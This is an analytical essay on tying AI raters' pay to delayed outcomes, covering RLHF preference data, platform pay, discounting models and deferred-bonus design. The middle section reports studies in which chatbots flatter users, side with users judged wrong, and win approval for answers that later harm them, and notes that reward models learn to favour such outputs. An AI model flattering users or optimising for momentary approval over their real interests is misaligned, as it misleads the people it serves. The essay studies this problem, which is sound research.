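# Paying human raters of AI outputs according to delayed downstream outcomes

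## How raters are paid now, and why later costs do not reach them

Raters are paid to compare or score the outputs of an AI model, and developers use their judgments to train or test the model. Most raters earn by the hour or by the task and are usually paid within a week or two. Some consequences of an output take longer to appear. Code that passes review can fail a month later, and advice that pleased someone can lead to a bad result. Outcome-based pay would tie part of a rater's earnings to these delayed outcomes, which are results of using an output that appear only after it is rated. The hope is that ratings would then reflect problems that raters now have no financial reason to look for.

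### From a comparison to a training signal

In the most common task, the rater reads a prompt and two responses, then marks which response is better, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on the subject, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. With either scale, developers generally keep only the record of which response won. The winning response may still be bad or incorrect, because the rater only has to judge it better than the other one.

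Developers turn these choices into training through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train a reward model, a second network that gives every response a numerical score r. The usual formula links the scores to the raters' choices like this:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a one-point lead for A gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The formula doesn't include time, so a problem that appears six weeks later lowers a response's score only if anticipating it changed a rater's choice. If raters tend to miss such problems, the language model learns to produce responses that cause them.

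Developers now use judgments by other AI models and automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, as well as human comparisons. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Developers who buy human comparisons want them fast, because comparisons of outputs from the model now in training are worth more than comparisons of an older model's. According to Lambert, vendors deliver the data in weekly batches, a typical contract runs for about six weeks, and the buyer hopes to see the model improving by week four or five. A bug that takes six weeks to appear would therefore show up when the contract was over.

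### What platforms pay for

Mercor, a start-up that recruits professionals to produce and grade training data, pays its hourly contractors each Wednesday for the work week that ended the previous Friday. Under its *Time Tracking & Pay Policies*, Mercor pays for honestly logged hours even when the work is poor. It withholds pay only for policy breaches, spam or bad-faith work, and time not spent on the project. Poor work can still end an assignment and hurt the contractor's chances of getting another. Mercor pays bonuses within seven days of a manager's approval, and it tells contractors that it cannot manually hold or delay a payout.

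Other projects pay by the task. At Alignerr, a platform for the same kind of work, raters are paid for a task only after it passes review, and on some projects they earn nothing for a completed task that the reviewer does not accept. Alignerr pays for each week by the Friday after it ends. Reviewers earn an hourly wage. Another recruiter, micro1, advertised a role with a fixed payment for tasks that it expected to take 12 hours each.

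Mercor advises its clients to start with hourly pay because, it says, people paid per task rush and choose the easy tasks. The company takes a fixed percentage of what its contractors earn, so it is not a neutral adviser, but the worry about rushing is reasonable. It also lists hybrids, including bonuses for volume and task rates that vary with quality. It warns that quality-based rates need an objective measure of quality and will probably lead to disputes. Some Mercor projects add weekly bonuses for top performers, according to the jobs site Built In.

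Hourly rates vary widely. At the top of the range, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising that rate for civil rights attorneys. For people who evaluate code, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) put the median advertised rate at $60 an hour on December 5, 2026, with a typical range of $35 to $140. That site earns referral commissions, and it is hard to tell from an advertised rate how many hours are on offer. Mercor gives $90 an hour as its average contracted rate. But the company pays 30,000 contractors a little over $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story. That is roughly $133 each, or an hour and a half of work at the average rate, so either most contractors work short days or many earn far less than $90 an hour.

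Ngo (2025), in *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, described a Mercor project that employed thousands of people at $21 an hour. Mercor ended the project in November 2025 and soon afterwards offered them places on a new one at $16. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, who earned a median of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at the computer for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for such time. More than half of those with a target time per task thought it was often too short for accurate work. The sample is small, and both organizations campaign on behalf of these workers. Still, people in this position would find it hard to wait months for part of their wages.

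Whether raters are paid by the hour or by the task, their pay depends on what someone can check within days. A contractor's manager can check the time log, a reviewer can check whether the rating followed the instructions, and a client can insert test questions with known answers. But the reviewer sees the same two responses as the rater, at nearly the same time, and can easily miss the same failure if it appears only later.

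### Two patches and three discount functions

Suppose a rater compares two patches, small changes to a program, that an AI model wrote to fix the same bug. Patch A is short and easy to read. Patch B is clumsier, but it closes each database connection after use, which A sometimes fails to do. Under heavy traffic the open connections pile up, and after about six weeks the server stops. The rater spends 20 minutes on the comparison at $60 an hour and receives the $20 about a month before any server stops.

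Suppose patch A's readability is worth $70 to the software team immediately, and a server failure in week six would cost the team $400. The probability of failure is 30% with A and 5% with B, so choosing A adds an expected cost of 0.25 × $400 = $100. If that later cost counts in full, B is the better patch by $30. A rater who counts less than 70% of it will pick A.

A discount function D(t) states this weight for a cost that arrives after a delay t, with D = 1 for a cost that arrives now. Economists mostly work with three forms. With t in weeks, they treat the failure as follows:

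| Form | Formula | Example values | Weight at six weeks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | D(t) = δ^t | δ = 0.95 | 0.74 | B |
| Hyperbolic | D(t) = 1 / (1 + kt) | k = 0.1 | 0.63 | A |
| Quasi-hyperbolic (beta-delta) | D(t) = βδ^t for t > 0 | β = 0.7, δ = 0.99 | 0.66 | A |

Exponential discounting reduces the weight given to a later cost by the same fraction with every week of delay. Hyperbolic discounting reduces it by a larger fraction in the early weeks than in later ones. In the beta-delta form, any delay multiplies the weight by β, and each further week reduces it only slightly.

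If the team instead installs the patch ten weeks from now, the benefit of A arrives in week 10 and the failure in week 16. An exponential discounter still picks B, because the ratio between the two weights has not changed. The hyperbolic discounter now compares $70 × 0.50 = $35 with $100 × 0.38 = $38 and switches to B. The beta-delta discounter also switches, because β now applies to both amounts and cancels out. This switch is the sign of present bias, an extra weight on what happens now beyond what any constant discount rate would give.

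A researcher could show raters many pairs of patches that differ in when the failure arrives, and fit one of these curves to their choices. The result is measured discounting, the rate at which a cost counts for less in ratings as it arrives later. This may not match how raters discount their own money, because the software team pays the $400. It also may not reflect impatience, because if later failures are harder to spot in the code, the curve will slope downwards even when every rater cares about week six as much as about today.

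### Approval at the time and results afterwards

The patches are invented, but there is recent evidence from chatbot conversations that people approve of outputs that serve them badly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leads people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really theirs, or act against their own values. A transcript rarely shows what happened next, so they mainly measured the potential for each of these. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, potential distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

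The approval figures come from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, of any of the three kinds, had a higher share of thumbs up than the overall average. Approval was well below average where the transcript showed that harm had followed, for instance when users sent a message that Claude had drafted and came back to say that they regretted it. But users who had visibly taken on a false belief still approved more often than average, presumably because they had not noticed anything wrong.

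The low approval among people with regrets is partly a product of the method, because the classifier identified these people partly by their expressions of regret. The thumbs ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. The above-average approval for risky conversations does not have the first problem. It is also the more important result here, because a rating given before any consequences appear is the closest equivalent to a paid rating.

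Sharma and colleagues also checked whether a reward model would correct for this. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected the answers that a standard Anthropic reward model scored highest. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The reward model did not favor such answers as strongly as users did, but it did little to screen them out.

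Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users and take their side, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a paper in Science. They ran experiments, so they can say more about cause. Across 11 leading models, the AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

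Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Half of the conditions used a sycophantic model and half used one that challenged the user. After talking to the sycophantic model, people were about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute. There, the sycophantic answers made them 62% and 43% more convinced that they were right, and 28% and 21% less willing to make amends. Participants still rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chat they were 13% more inclined to come back to the model. The researchers measured all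 of this right after the conversation. They did not follow up on whether any friendship suffered, so the delayed harm is inferred from what people said they intended to do.

Neither study used professional raters. Sharma and colleagues counted thumbs ratings that users gave in their own conversations, while Cheng and colleagues recruited participants who either discussed a conflict of their own or imagined themselves in someone else's and judged a ready-made reply. Paid raters often judge answers to a stranger's question by following written instructions, and flattery aimed at someone else may well sway them less. Lambert mentions the related open question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses, and traces it to the researcher John Schulman. However, a user who gets bad advice eventually lives through the consequences and can change their mind about it,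 whereas a paid rater has moved on to the next task and will ordinarily never hear what happened.

### Three ways to pay for the outcome

A company could tie a rater's pay to the later outcome in at least three ways. It could offer a deferred bonus, promised at the time of the rating and paid later if the outcome is good. It could ask the rater for a forecast, such as a 30% chance that patch A brings the server down, and pay by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which raters maximize their expected pay by reporting their true beliefs. Or it could base pay on audits, which are costly but more reliable checks of a random sample of ratings, including a long follow-up of what happened. No published study appears to have paid AI raters in any of these ways and measured the change in how much they discount later outcomes. The nearest evidence comes from lending, gig work and forecasting.

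Any such scheme needs an outcome window, the period after the rating during which outcomes count towards pay, and a payment date, when the rater gets the money. With an eight-week window, the company learns of a server failure in week six, but it can't confirm that there was no failure until week eight. If it settles bonuses once a quarter, the rater may wait until week 13. The window determines which costs can affect pay. A four-week window would close before patch A failed, so the rater would have no reason to look for the open connections. The payment date affects how much the bonus is worth to the rater on the day of the rating. To a rater who discounts money hyperbolically with k = 0.1 per week, a $10 bonus is worth $5.56 if it comes in week eight and $4.35 if it comes in week 13, even though the company already knows the outcome by week eight.

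## How outcome-based pay can change the discounting measured in ratings

A bonus for good outcomes can lower measured discounting for some later downsides and raise it for others. The direction depends on the outcome window and on what the bonus rewards. Both effects are easy to calculate with a simple model of a rater's choice.

### Reading a discount rate off ratings

Suppose that an output is worth v − w(τ)c to the rater. Here v is the visible benefit to the user, c is a cost that reaches the user after a delay τ, and w(τ) is the rater's discount function for costs to users. Raters don't always pick the output they value more, especially when two outputs are close, so the model turns the difference in value into a probability:

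P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−λ[(v_A − v_B) − w(τ)(c_A − c_B)])

This is the same logit curve that developers use to train reward models, with each score written as a benefit minus a weighted cost. λ measures how closely choices follow the difference in value. When λ is near zero, raters choose almost at random.

To estimate w(τ), a researcher needs pairs of outputs whose later costs are already on record at several delays, such as old patches with a year of bug reports. Fitting the curve to the choices at one delay gives a coefficient of λ on visible benefit and −λw(τ) on later cost. Dividing the second by the first and dropping the minus sign gives w(τ). If the coefficients are 0.052 per dollar of benefit and −0.040 per dollar of cost at 30 days, then w(30) = 0.77. Under the hyperbolic form w = 1/(1 + kτ), k = (1/w − 1)/τ, or 0.01 per day in this example. Repeating this at other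 delays shows whether a single k fits them all. The researcher should also include some pairs with immediate costs, because a rater may weigh any cost more heavily than an equal benefit, regardless of delay.

Another method is to find the point of indifference. *Utility Engineering* (2025) did this with language models by offering each one a choice between $1,000 now and some multiple of it after 1 to 60 months. The weight at each delay was the reciprocal of the multiple at which the model was indifferent. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's answers closely. With raters, a researcher would raise the later cost until they split evenly between the two outputs.

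A discount rate k of 0.01 per day is a plausible starting value. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) gives about 0.013 for human controls on a standard questionnaire and less than 0.005 for language models. But the questionnaire is about money people would receive themselves, and nobody has published a k for the harm that raters' choices cause users.

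The estimate also relies on errors being random. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found systematic inconsistency in two preference datasets. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If careless raters tend to pick the shorter or friendlier answer, and those answers tend to fail later, the fitted k will be too high. Estimating k from choices alone also biases it upward, but by less. In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025), adding response times to the model made almost 90% of 100 decision makers look slightly more patient.

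### Inside and outside the outcome window

Now suppose that the company uses whichever output the rater picks, adds up its benefits and costs over a 90-day outcome window, and pays the rater a share of the net result. Let κ be the strength of this bonus, meaning its size multiplied by the rater's own discount on money that arrives at the payment date. The scale is relative to how much the rater already cared about the visible benefit, so κ = 2 means that the bonus adds twice as much again. If the cost arrives inside the window, the output is now worth

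v − w(τ)c + κ(v − c) = (1 + κ)v − (w(τ) + κ)c

to the rater. Dividing the cost coefficient by the benefit coefficient, as before, gives a new measured weight of (w + κ)/(1 + κ), which is closer to 1 than w was. If the cost arrives after the window has closed, the bonus still rewards v but takes no account of c. The output is then worth (1 + κ)v − w(τ)c, and the measured weight falls to w/(1 + κ).

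The table below shows the weights for k = 0.01 per day and κ = 2. The last column is for a bonus that only penalizes costs.

| Delay of the cost | Weight without a bonus | Weight with a bonus on the net result | Measured k with that bonus | Weight with a penalty for costs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.003 | 2.77 |
| 60 days | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.002 | 2.63 |
| 90 days | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.002 | 2.53 |
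| 91 days | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.052 | 0.52 |
| 180 days | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.36 |

For a cost at 30 days, measured k falls from 0.01 to about 0.003, but for a cost at 180 days it rises to about 0.04. A researcher who tested only the first two months would therefore conclude that the bonus had greatly reduced discounting, while one who tested only at six months would conclude that it had made raters four times as impatient. A single hyperbola no longer describes these raters, because the weight they give a cost drops by about 80% between day 90 and day 91.

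In the two-patch example, a rater with k = 0.01 per day gives the six-week server failure a weight of 0.70. The extra $100 of expected cost then feels like $70, almost exactly the value of patch A's readability, so the rater is nearly indifferent. The bonus raises the weight to 0.90, and the rater clearly prefers patch B. In a different pair, one patch offers $30 more in visible benefit but will cost $100 more on day 180. Without the bonus, the later cost feels like $36, so the rater rejects that patch. With the bonus, it feels like only $12, so the rater picks that patch even though it is worse.

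In the earlier example, the coefficient on a 180-day cost stays at 0.019 per dollar, while the coefficient on visible benefit triples from 0.052 to 0.156. The rater gives the delayed cost the same absolute weight as before, but only a third as much weight relative to the visible benefit. This is still a problem for the developer, because a reward model learns how raters trade benefits against costs. A trial should report both coefficients as well as k, to show whether the absolute weight on delayed costs has changed.

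Hospitals face a window of this kind. Insurers and other buyers judge surgery partly by deaths within 30 days, which could tempt a hospital to keep a dying patient alive until day 31. *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity* found no rise in deaths just after day 30 among 1,725,291 surgical patients, either overall or at any of the 158 hospitals tested. The threshold for each hospital was very strict, so the tests could have missed small shifts. Postponing a death is also much harder than clicking on the output whose problems come later, and being caught doing it is much worse. The model's edge effect could therefore occur among raters even if it doesn't among surgeons.

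A bonus that only penalizes costs, such as a payment the rater loses if the server goes down within 90 days, avoids this problem. The output is worth v − (w + κ)c to the rater inside the window and v − wc outside it, so the bonus doesn't change the weight of costs after day 90. But a large penalty can give early costs too much weight. With κ = 2, a 30-day cost gets a weight of 2.77, and the rater would reject a patch that offered $200 more in benefits for $100 more in expected cost. Developers who trained on such ratings could end up with a model that avoids any visible risk of early failure. A penalty of κ = 0.23 would bring the 30-day weight to exactly 1, but a 90-day cost would need κ = 0.47. To give every cost in the window its full weight, the penalty has to grow with the delay, and the company would need to know w(τ) before setting the amounts.

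### The rater's impatience about pay

Two kinds of impatience appear in this model. The weight w(τ) is about costs to users. The rater's discount on their own money appears only in κ, which can be written out as

κ = b × D(T) / a

where b is the rater's share of each dollar of net result, D(T) is the value today of a dollar paid to the rater on the payment date T, and a is how much of their own money a rater would give up to bring the user one more dollar of immediate benefit. If a is one cent, a fairly small bonus has a large effect.

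*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) estimated discount rates for 2,058 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, which also supplies raters for AI research. The median rate was 483% a year, which makes a dollar in 90 days worth about 65 cents today. If a is one cent, a share of 3.1 cents per dollar would then give κ = 2. These people may be more patient than the average rater, because the sample includes only those who finished all four waves of surveys, out of 2,509 who began, and the $10 bonus for finishing came at the end.

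If the company paid on day 180 instead, the same share would give κ = 1.3. The measured weight of a 30-day cost would fall only from 0.92 to 0.90, because κ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of (w + κ)/(1 + κ). A failure on day 5 and a failure on day 85 reduce the rater's pay by the same amount on the same date, so even a rater who badly wants to be paid now has an equal reason to look for early and late failures, as long as both fall inside the window.

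*What Motivates Effort?* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016) tested delayed pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers pressed two keys in alternation for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair of presses. They averaged 1,521 points with no bonus. A bonus of one cent per 100 points raised this to 2,029 when the money came within 24 hours, 2,004 when it came after two weeks and 1,970 after four. The four-week bonus kept 88% of the extra effort, but effort is a poor measure of how much these workers discounted delayed money, because they responded weakly to the amount of money too. A bonus a tenth of the size still produced 1,883 points. Allowing for this, DellaVigna and Pope estimated that a dollar lost about a quarter of its value per week. The 95% interval ran from a loss of two thirds to a gain of half, so the experiment gives very little information about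 D(T).

Trust also affects κ, because a rater who doubts that the bonus will be paid will value it less. In a survey of Mechanical Turk workers, *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), 73% said that bonuses increased their effort, but some added that this held only if the requester had a good reputation. Reputation matters much more when the bonus is due in three months than when it is due within a week.

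A researcher can't use a rater's impatience about money as a substitute for w(τ). *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Wang, 2025) combined 86 studies and estimated the present-bias factor β, where 1 means no present bias, at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards. The two kinds of impatience may still be correlated in some jobs. In lending, impatient loan officers approve more bad loans.

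### Choosing for other people

Since w(τ) concerns somebody else's costs, the most relevant experiments have people choose for others. Kölle and Wenner (2021), in *Is Generosity Time-Inconsistent?*, had 240 people divide a tedious encryption job between two dates a week apart. Participants chose for themselves and for another participant, once in advance and once on the first date, when some of the work was due immediately. When choosing for themselves, they put off more work if it was about to start, with an estimated β of 0.91 to 0.92. For the other person, the estimated β was 0.97, which was not statistically different from 1.

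de Oliveira (2020), in *(Im)patience by Proxy*, reports the opposite tendency. The experiment used 220 people, who came in pairs of friends and divided an hour of pointless typing between that day and a session six weeks later. When moving work between the dates was free, they did about 39 of the 60 minutes at once, apparently to get it out of the way. They assigned other people 2.1 fewer minutes of immediate work than they assigned themselves, with a gap of 1.4 minutes for friends and 2.8 for strangers. This means that they pushed more of the cost into the future when it was someone else's. In a separate survey, people tended to think that others were less patient than they were, so they may simply have tried to give others what they wanted. When participants saw how patient a friend claimed to be, the gap for friends disappeared, although the change was too small to rule out chance. The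 gap for strangers hardly moved.

De Oliveira suggests that most earlier studies found more patience for others, or no difference, because they used money or snacks, while de Oliveira's used unpleasant work. That can't explain the conflict with Kölle and Wenner, who also used unpleasant work. The results may instead conflict because the experiments measured different things. Kölle and Wenner isolated present bias by comparing the same choice at two moments, while de Oliveira compared how much work people put off in a single sitting. People could show less present bias when choosing for others and still believe that others prefer to postpone their work.

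Studies with money and other rewards disagree too. In *Decisions for Others Become Less Impulsive the Further Away They Are*, Ziegler and Tunney (2012) asked people to make hypothetical choices for relatives and strangers, such as between $500 now and $1,000 next week. People chose more patiently when the relationship was more distant. In de Oliveira's literature review, one experiment found more patience on behalf of a charity, and two found no difference when people chose for a spouse or a stranger. If anything, the studies suggest that people are as patient or more patient when choosing for others.

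If raters are like Kölle and Wenner's participants, they have little present bias about users' costs, so a bonus has little to correct. With w = 0.97 and κ = 2, the bonus on net results raises the weight inside the window only to 0.99 but cuts the weight outside to 0.32. The company would be paying to make ratings barely better on early costs and much worse on late ones. However, these experiments cover a few weeks at most, and the participants knew exactly what work they were assigning and when it would be due, whereas raters have to work out for themselves that a cost exists.

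A bonus also changes the kind of choice the rater makes. Raters on ordinary pay choose for the user and have almost nothing of their own at stake. With a bonus, their own money depends on what happens to the user. Kölle and Wenner found that when people had to divide work between themselves and someone else, the difference in present bias disappeared. A person's present bias in one setting also did not predict their bias in the other. *Intertemporal prosocial behavior*, a research review, describes a longer experiment with donations to charity, in which trade-offs between oneself and others again had their own time pattern. So the w(τ) that a researcher measures before introducing a bonus may not apply afterwards, although the formulas above assume that it does.

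### Effort, beliefs and weights

A low measured weight can come from overlooking or underestimating later costs rather than from impatience. If raters notice a share q of the later costs and estimate those at m times their true expected value, the measured weight is roughly q × m × w. A rater who gave week six full weight but overlooked the open database connections in three pairs out of ten would show a weight of about 0.70, the same as k = 0.01 gives at six weeks. A rater who also gave week six full weight and found the connections every time, but thought they raised the chance of a server failure by 15 percentage points when the true figure is 25, would show a weight of 0.60. Both errors probably grow with the delay, so either can be mistaken for discounting.

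Outcome-based pay can therefore change measured discounting in three ways. It can make raters put in more effort and find more of the costs, which raises q. Over time, it can give them more accurate beliefs about how often a flaw leads to a failure, which brings m closer to 1. It can also change the weights they place on costs they already know about, as in the formulas above. For a rater with w = 1 and q = 0.7, the bonus doesn't change the weight on known costs inside the window, because (1 + κ)/(1 + κ) is always 1. The measured weight stays at 0.70, however large the bonus, until the rater puts in more effort and finds more of the costs.

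People may pay less attention when they decide for others. In *Behavioral Economic Phenomena in Decision-Making for Others*, participants made broadly similar choices for themselves and for others, but more of their choices for others followed no interpretable preference. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an inattentive rater as someone who judges a pair carefully with some probability and otherwise picks at random. Such random picks shrink the benefit and cost coefficients by a similar proportion, so they make the estimate of w noisier without changing it much. But the estimate falls when raters start reading the outputs and stop before they reach the later problem.

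No published study appears to have tested such pay on AI raters, so none of the three effects has been estimated directly. Liu and colleagues analyze bonus contracts for raters, but their contracts reward consistency in a rater's answers because they consider the trained model's performance too indirect, delayed and noisy a measure of one person's work. A rater who ignored every later harm could still be perfectly consistent and collect the full bonus.

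The closest experiment paid for accuracy that the researchers could check immediately. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people on Prolific to judge whether sentences written by the Gemini model were factually correct. Some could double their hourly pay by completing at least six ratings and getting at least 80% right. On 280 sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about, raters without AI help were 68.9% accurate with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. On the sentences that the fact-checker had judged wrongly, which were also harder for people, they were 67.1% accurate with the bonus and 61.4% without it. The bonus also slowed raters down, and it did not improve accuracy for those who saw the fact-checker's evidence.

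This is weak support for the effort channel. Raters took more time and seem to have done somewhat better on the hard cases, which would include outputs with hidden later problems. But the result on hard cases only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and Jain and colleagues made many comparisons. The 80% threshold may also have discouraged raters, since the average rater was well below it. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) supports the view that performance pay helps only where extra effort can improve the work. Extra effort probably helps a rater find an unclosed connection in a patch, but it may not help them predict whether career advice will turn out badly.

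### A trial that could tell them apart

A trial can separate the channels by randomly assigning raters to receive information about outcomes, outcome-based pay, both or neither. Raters given information would learn after each batch what had happened to the outputs they had rated. Raters given only outcome-based pay would earn the bonus but hear nothing about individual results until the trial ended. Using old outputs whose outcomes are already known would let the trial run within days, provided that raters could not look those outcomes up. It would also let the researcher choose the payment date, and so test κ by paying half of the raters who earn the bonus at once and half after three months. For new outputs, simulated consequences could replace the information about real outcomes.

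In half of the pairs, the screen should show the later problem and when it might occur, for example "25% higher chance of a server failure in week six". Raters have nothing to find or estimate in these pairs, so any change in the measured weight comes from the weights channel. In the other half, raters would have to find the problem themselves. Some delays should be shorter than the window and others longer.

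If information works by improving beliefs, raters in the information arm should weight hidden costs more accurately and stated costs the same as before. Pay without information should make raters work more slowly and find more hidden costs. It should also raise the weight they give to stated costs inside the window and, if the bonus depends on net results, lower the weight they give to stated costs outside it. Pay should have two opposing effects on hidden costs beyond the window. A rater who reads more carefully will find some six-month problems along with the six-week ones, but has less reason to let them decide the choice. The arm with both pay and information would show whether raters learn more from outcomes when money depends on them. Asking a random subset of raters, after they have chosen, for the probability of failure would measure beliefs directly. Asking all raters would be unwise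 because they would learn from the question what to look for.

Raters might also work harder because they are grateful for more money. A fifth arm could test this by paying the same average amount regardless of outcomes. The effect would probably be small, because in DellaVigna and Pope's experiment an unconditional gift of 40 cents raised the average score by only 81 points, while the one-cent piece rate raised it by 508.

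The researcher would have to keep working conditions the same in every arm. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that labeling conditions can shift raters' preferences, and a bonus that leads raters to work longer sessions could change their ratings simply by tiring them. The analysis should also include everyone assigned to an arm, even those who quit. If patient raters stay longer when pay comes late, the average k among those who remain could fall even if no individual rater's k changed.

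## Bonuses deferred until the outcome is known

A deferred bonus is the simplest form of outcome-based pay. It has to be many times larger than the value of the extra effort it is meant to encourage. The best experiment on the subject suggests that people put in much less extra effort when the money comes three months late.

### From the rating to the payment

Suppose the software team from the earlier example adopts such a bonus. Before the rater starts, the team states the size of the bonus, what counts as a failure and when it will pay. The rater compares the two patches for the usual hourly wage and picks one. The team installs that patch and records who chose it, so that a crash in week six can be traced back to the rating. It then watches the patch for an outcome window of eight weeks. The rater gets the bonus on the payment date if the server has stayed up throughout the window, and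 otherwise receives only the hourly wage.

The team only sees what happens to the patch it installs, so a rater who correctly prefers a mediocre patch to a terrible one loses the bonus if the mediocre patch fails, while a rater who picks the worse of two good patches will usually get it.

### The smallest bonus that works

Let e be what a careful review costs the rater, in money, compared with a quick one. Let p be the chance of a good outcome after a careful review and p − Δp the chance after a quick one. A bonus B that arrives after a delay T is worth βδ^T × B to the rater today, in the beta-delta form. A careful rater can therefore expect p × βδ^T × B − e, and a quick one (p − Δp) × βδ^T × B. The careful review is worthwhile if

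B ≥ e / (Δp × βδ^T)

Suppose careful review takes two extra minutes, worth $0.50 at $15 an hour. It raises the chance of a good outcome from 85% to 90%, and the rater values a dollar on the payment date at 80 cents today. The smallest bonus that makes the extra effort worthwhile is 0.50 / (0.05 × 0.8) = $12.50. The 5-point gain is a quite generous assumption. It would arise if careful review changed the rater's choice in one pair out of five, and each change cut the risk of failure from 30% to 5%, as in the two-patch example.

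Since 90% of the outcomes are good, the company can expect to pay $11.25 in bonuses per rating, on top of the $20 for the rater's time. It gets 50 cents' worth of extra effort in return, because a quick rater would collect the bonus 85% of the time anyway.

Fines would be far cheaper for the company. It could pay $1.88 for a good outcome and charge the rater $10.63 for a bad one. The difference is still about $12.50, so the rater has the same reason to be careful, but the expected bill falls to about 63 cents. Limited liability rules this out, because the company can cut a rater's pay to zero or to the guaranteed base but can't charge the rater for the harm.

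The company could recover some of the money by cutting base pay. A rater values the expected $11.25 bonus at $9.00 today, or $8.50 after subtracting the cost of the effort. If the base fell from $20 to $11.50, the rater would be as well off as before, and the company would pay $22.75 in total. The extra $2.75 consists of 50 cents for the effort and the $2.25 by which the rater discounts the bonus because it arrives late. But half of the rater's expected income would arrive late and depend partly on luck, which few of the data workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey could afford.

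The required bonus depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured for raters. If careful review adds only 2.5 points, the bonus doubles to $25. A bonus due in 90 days would have to be about $15 using the median discount rate in the Twin-2K-500 survey, while one due in 13 weeks would have to be about $420 using DellaVigna and Pope's very imprecise central estimate. A company would have to run a pilot before setting the amount. It could also pool many ratings before paying, so that the bonus depended less on luck.

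### How long to wait

Waiting longer to pay has a drawback, but it also brings more failures to light. In *Only Time Will Tell*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2019) worked out the best time to pay in jobs of this kind. In their model, a worker makes one hidden choice between a careful and a careless action, and evidence about that choice arrives gradually. The worker is more impatient than the company and has limited liability.

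They measure the evidence by how much less likely a given record would be if the worker had been careless. For a patch that has not yet failed, this informativeness is

I(T) = 1 − (chance of no failure by T after a quick review) / (chance of no failure by T after a careful review)

In the example, I = 1 − 0.85/0.90 = 0.056. If D(T) is again today's value of a dollar paid at T, the expected cost of the smallest bonus is e / (I(T) × D(T)), or 0.50 / (0.056 × 0.8) = $11.25. The company should therefore choose the date at which I × D is highest. It should keep waiting as long as informativeness grows by a larger percentage each week than D falls because of the rater's impatience.

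The table below extends the example. It assumes that failures keep appearing at the same rate, that each eight weeks of delay reduces a payment's value to the rater by 20%, and that the company values money the same whenever it is paid.

| Payment date | No failure yet, careful review | No failure yet, quick review | Value today of $1 | Smallest bonus | Expected bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 8 | 90% | 85% | $0.80 | $12.50 | $11.25 |
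| Week 16 | 81% | 72% | $0.64 | $8.93 | $7.23 |
| Week 24 | 73% | 61% | $0.51 | $8.50 | $6.20 |
| Week 32 | 66% | 52% | $0.41 | $9.10 | $5.97 |
| Week 40 | 59% | 44% | $0.33 | $10.40 | $6.14 |
| Week 48 | 53% | 38% | $0.26 | $12.36 | $6.57 |

The bill is lowest if bonuses are paid around week 32, at little more than half of what it would be in week 8. Most of the saving comes in the first 16 weeks, so a company worried about losing raters could pay much earlier than week 32 at a small extra cost. But if nearly all failures appear by week 8, the company gains nothing by waiting longer.

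The best date also depends on how the rater discounts future pay. Present bias (β) raises the cost of the bonus by the same proportion at every later date, so δ affects the choice among those dates but β doesn't. With the earlier values of β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99 per week, the best date in this example would be around week 75.

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp find that if a worker doesn't mind risk, the company should pay only for the best possible record, which here means no failures. It should pay on a single date if the bonus alone makes the job better than anything else the worker could get. Otherwise, the company has to offer more in total. It then needs less evidence to motivate the worker, so it can pay sooner. It may also want two payment dates, but never more. The early payment mainly keeps the worker in the job, and the late one uses evidence that arrives late. The average wait gets shorter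 as the worker's other job offers improve, and longer as careful work takes more effort.

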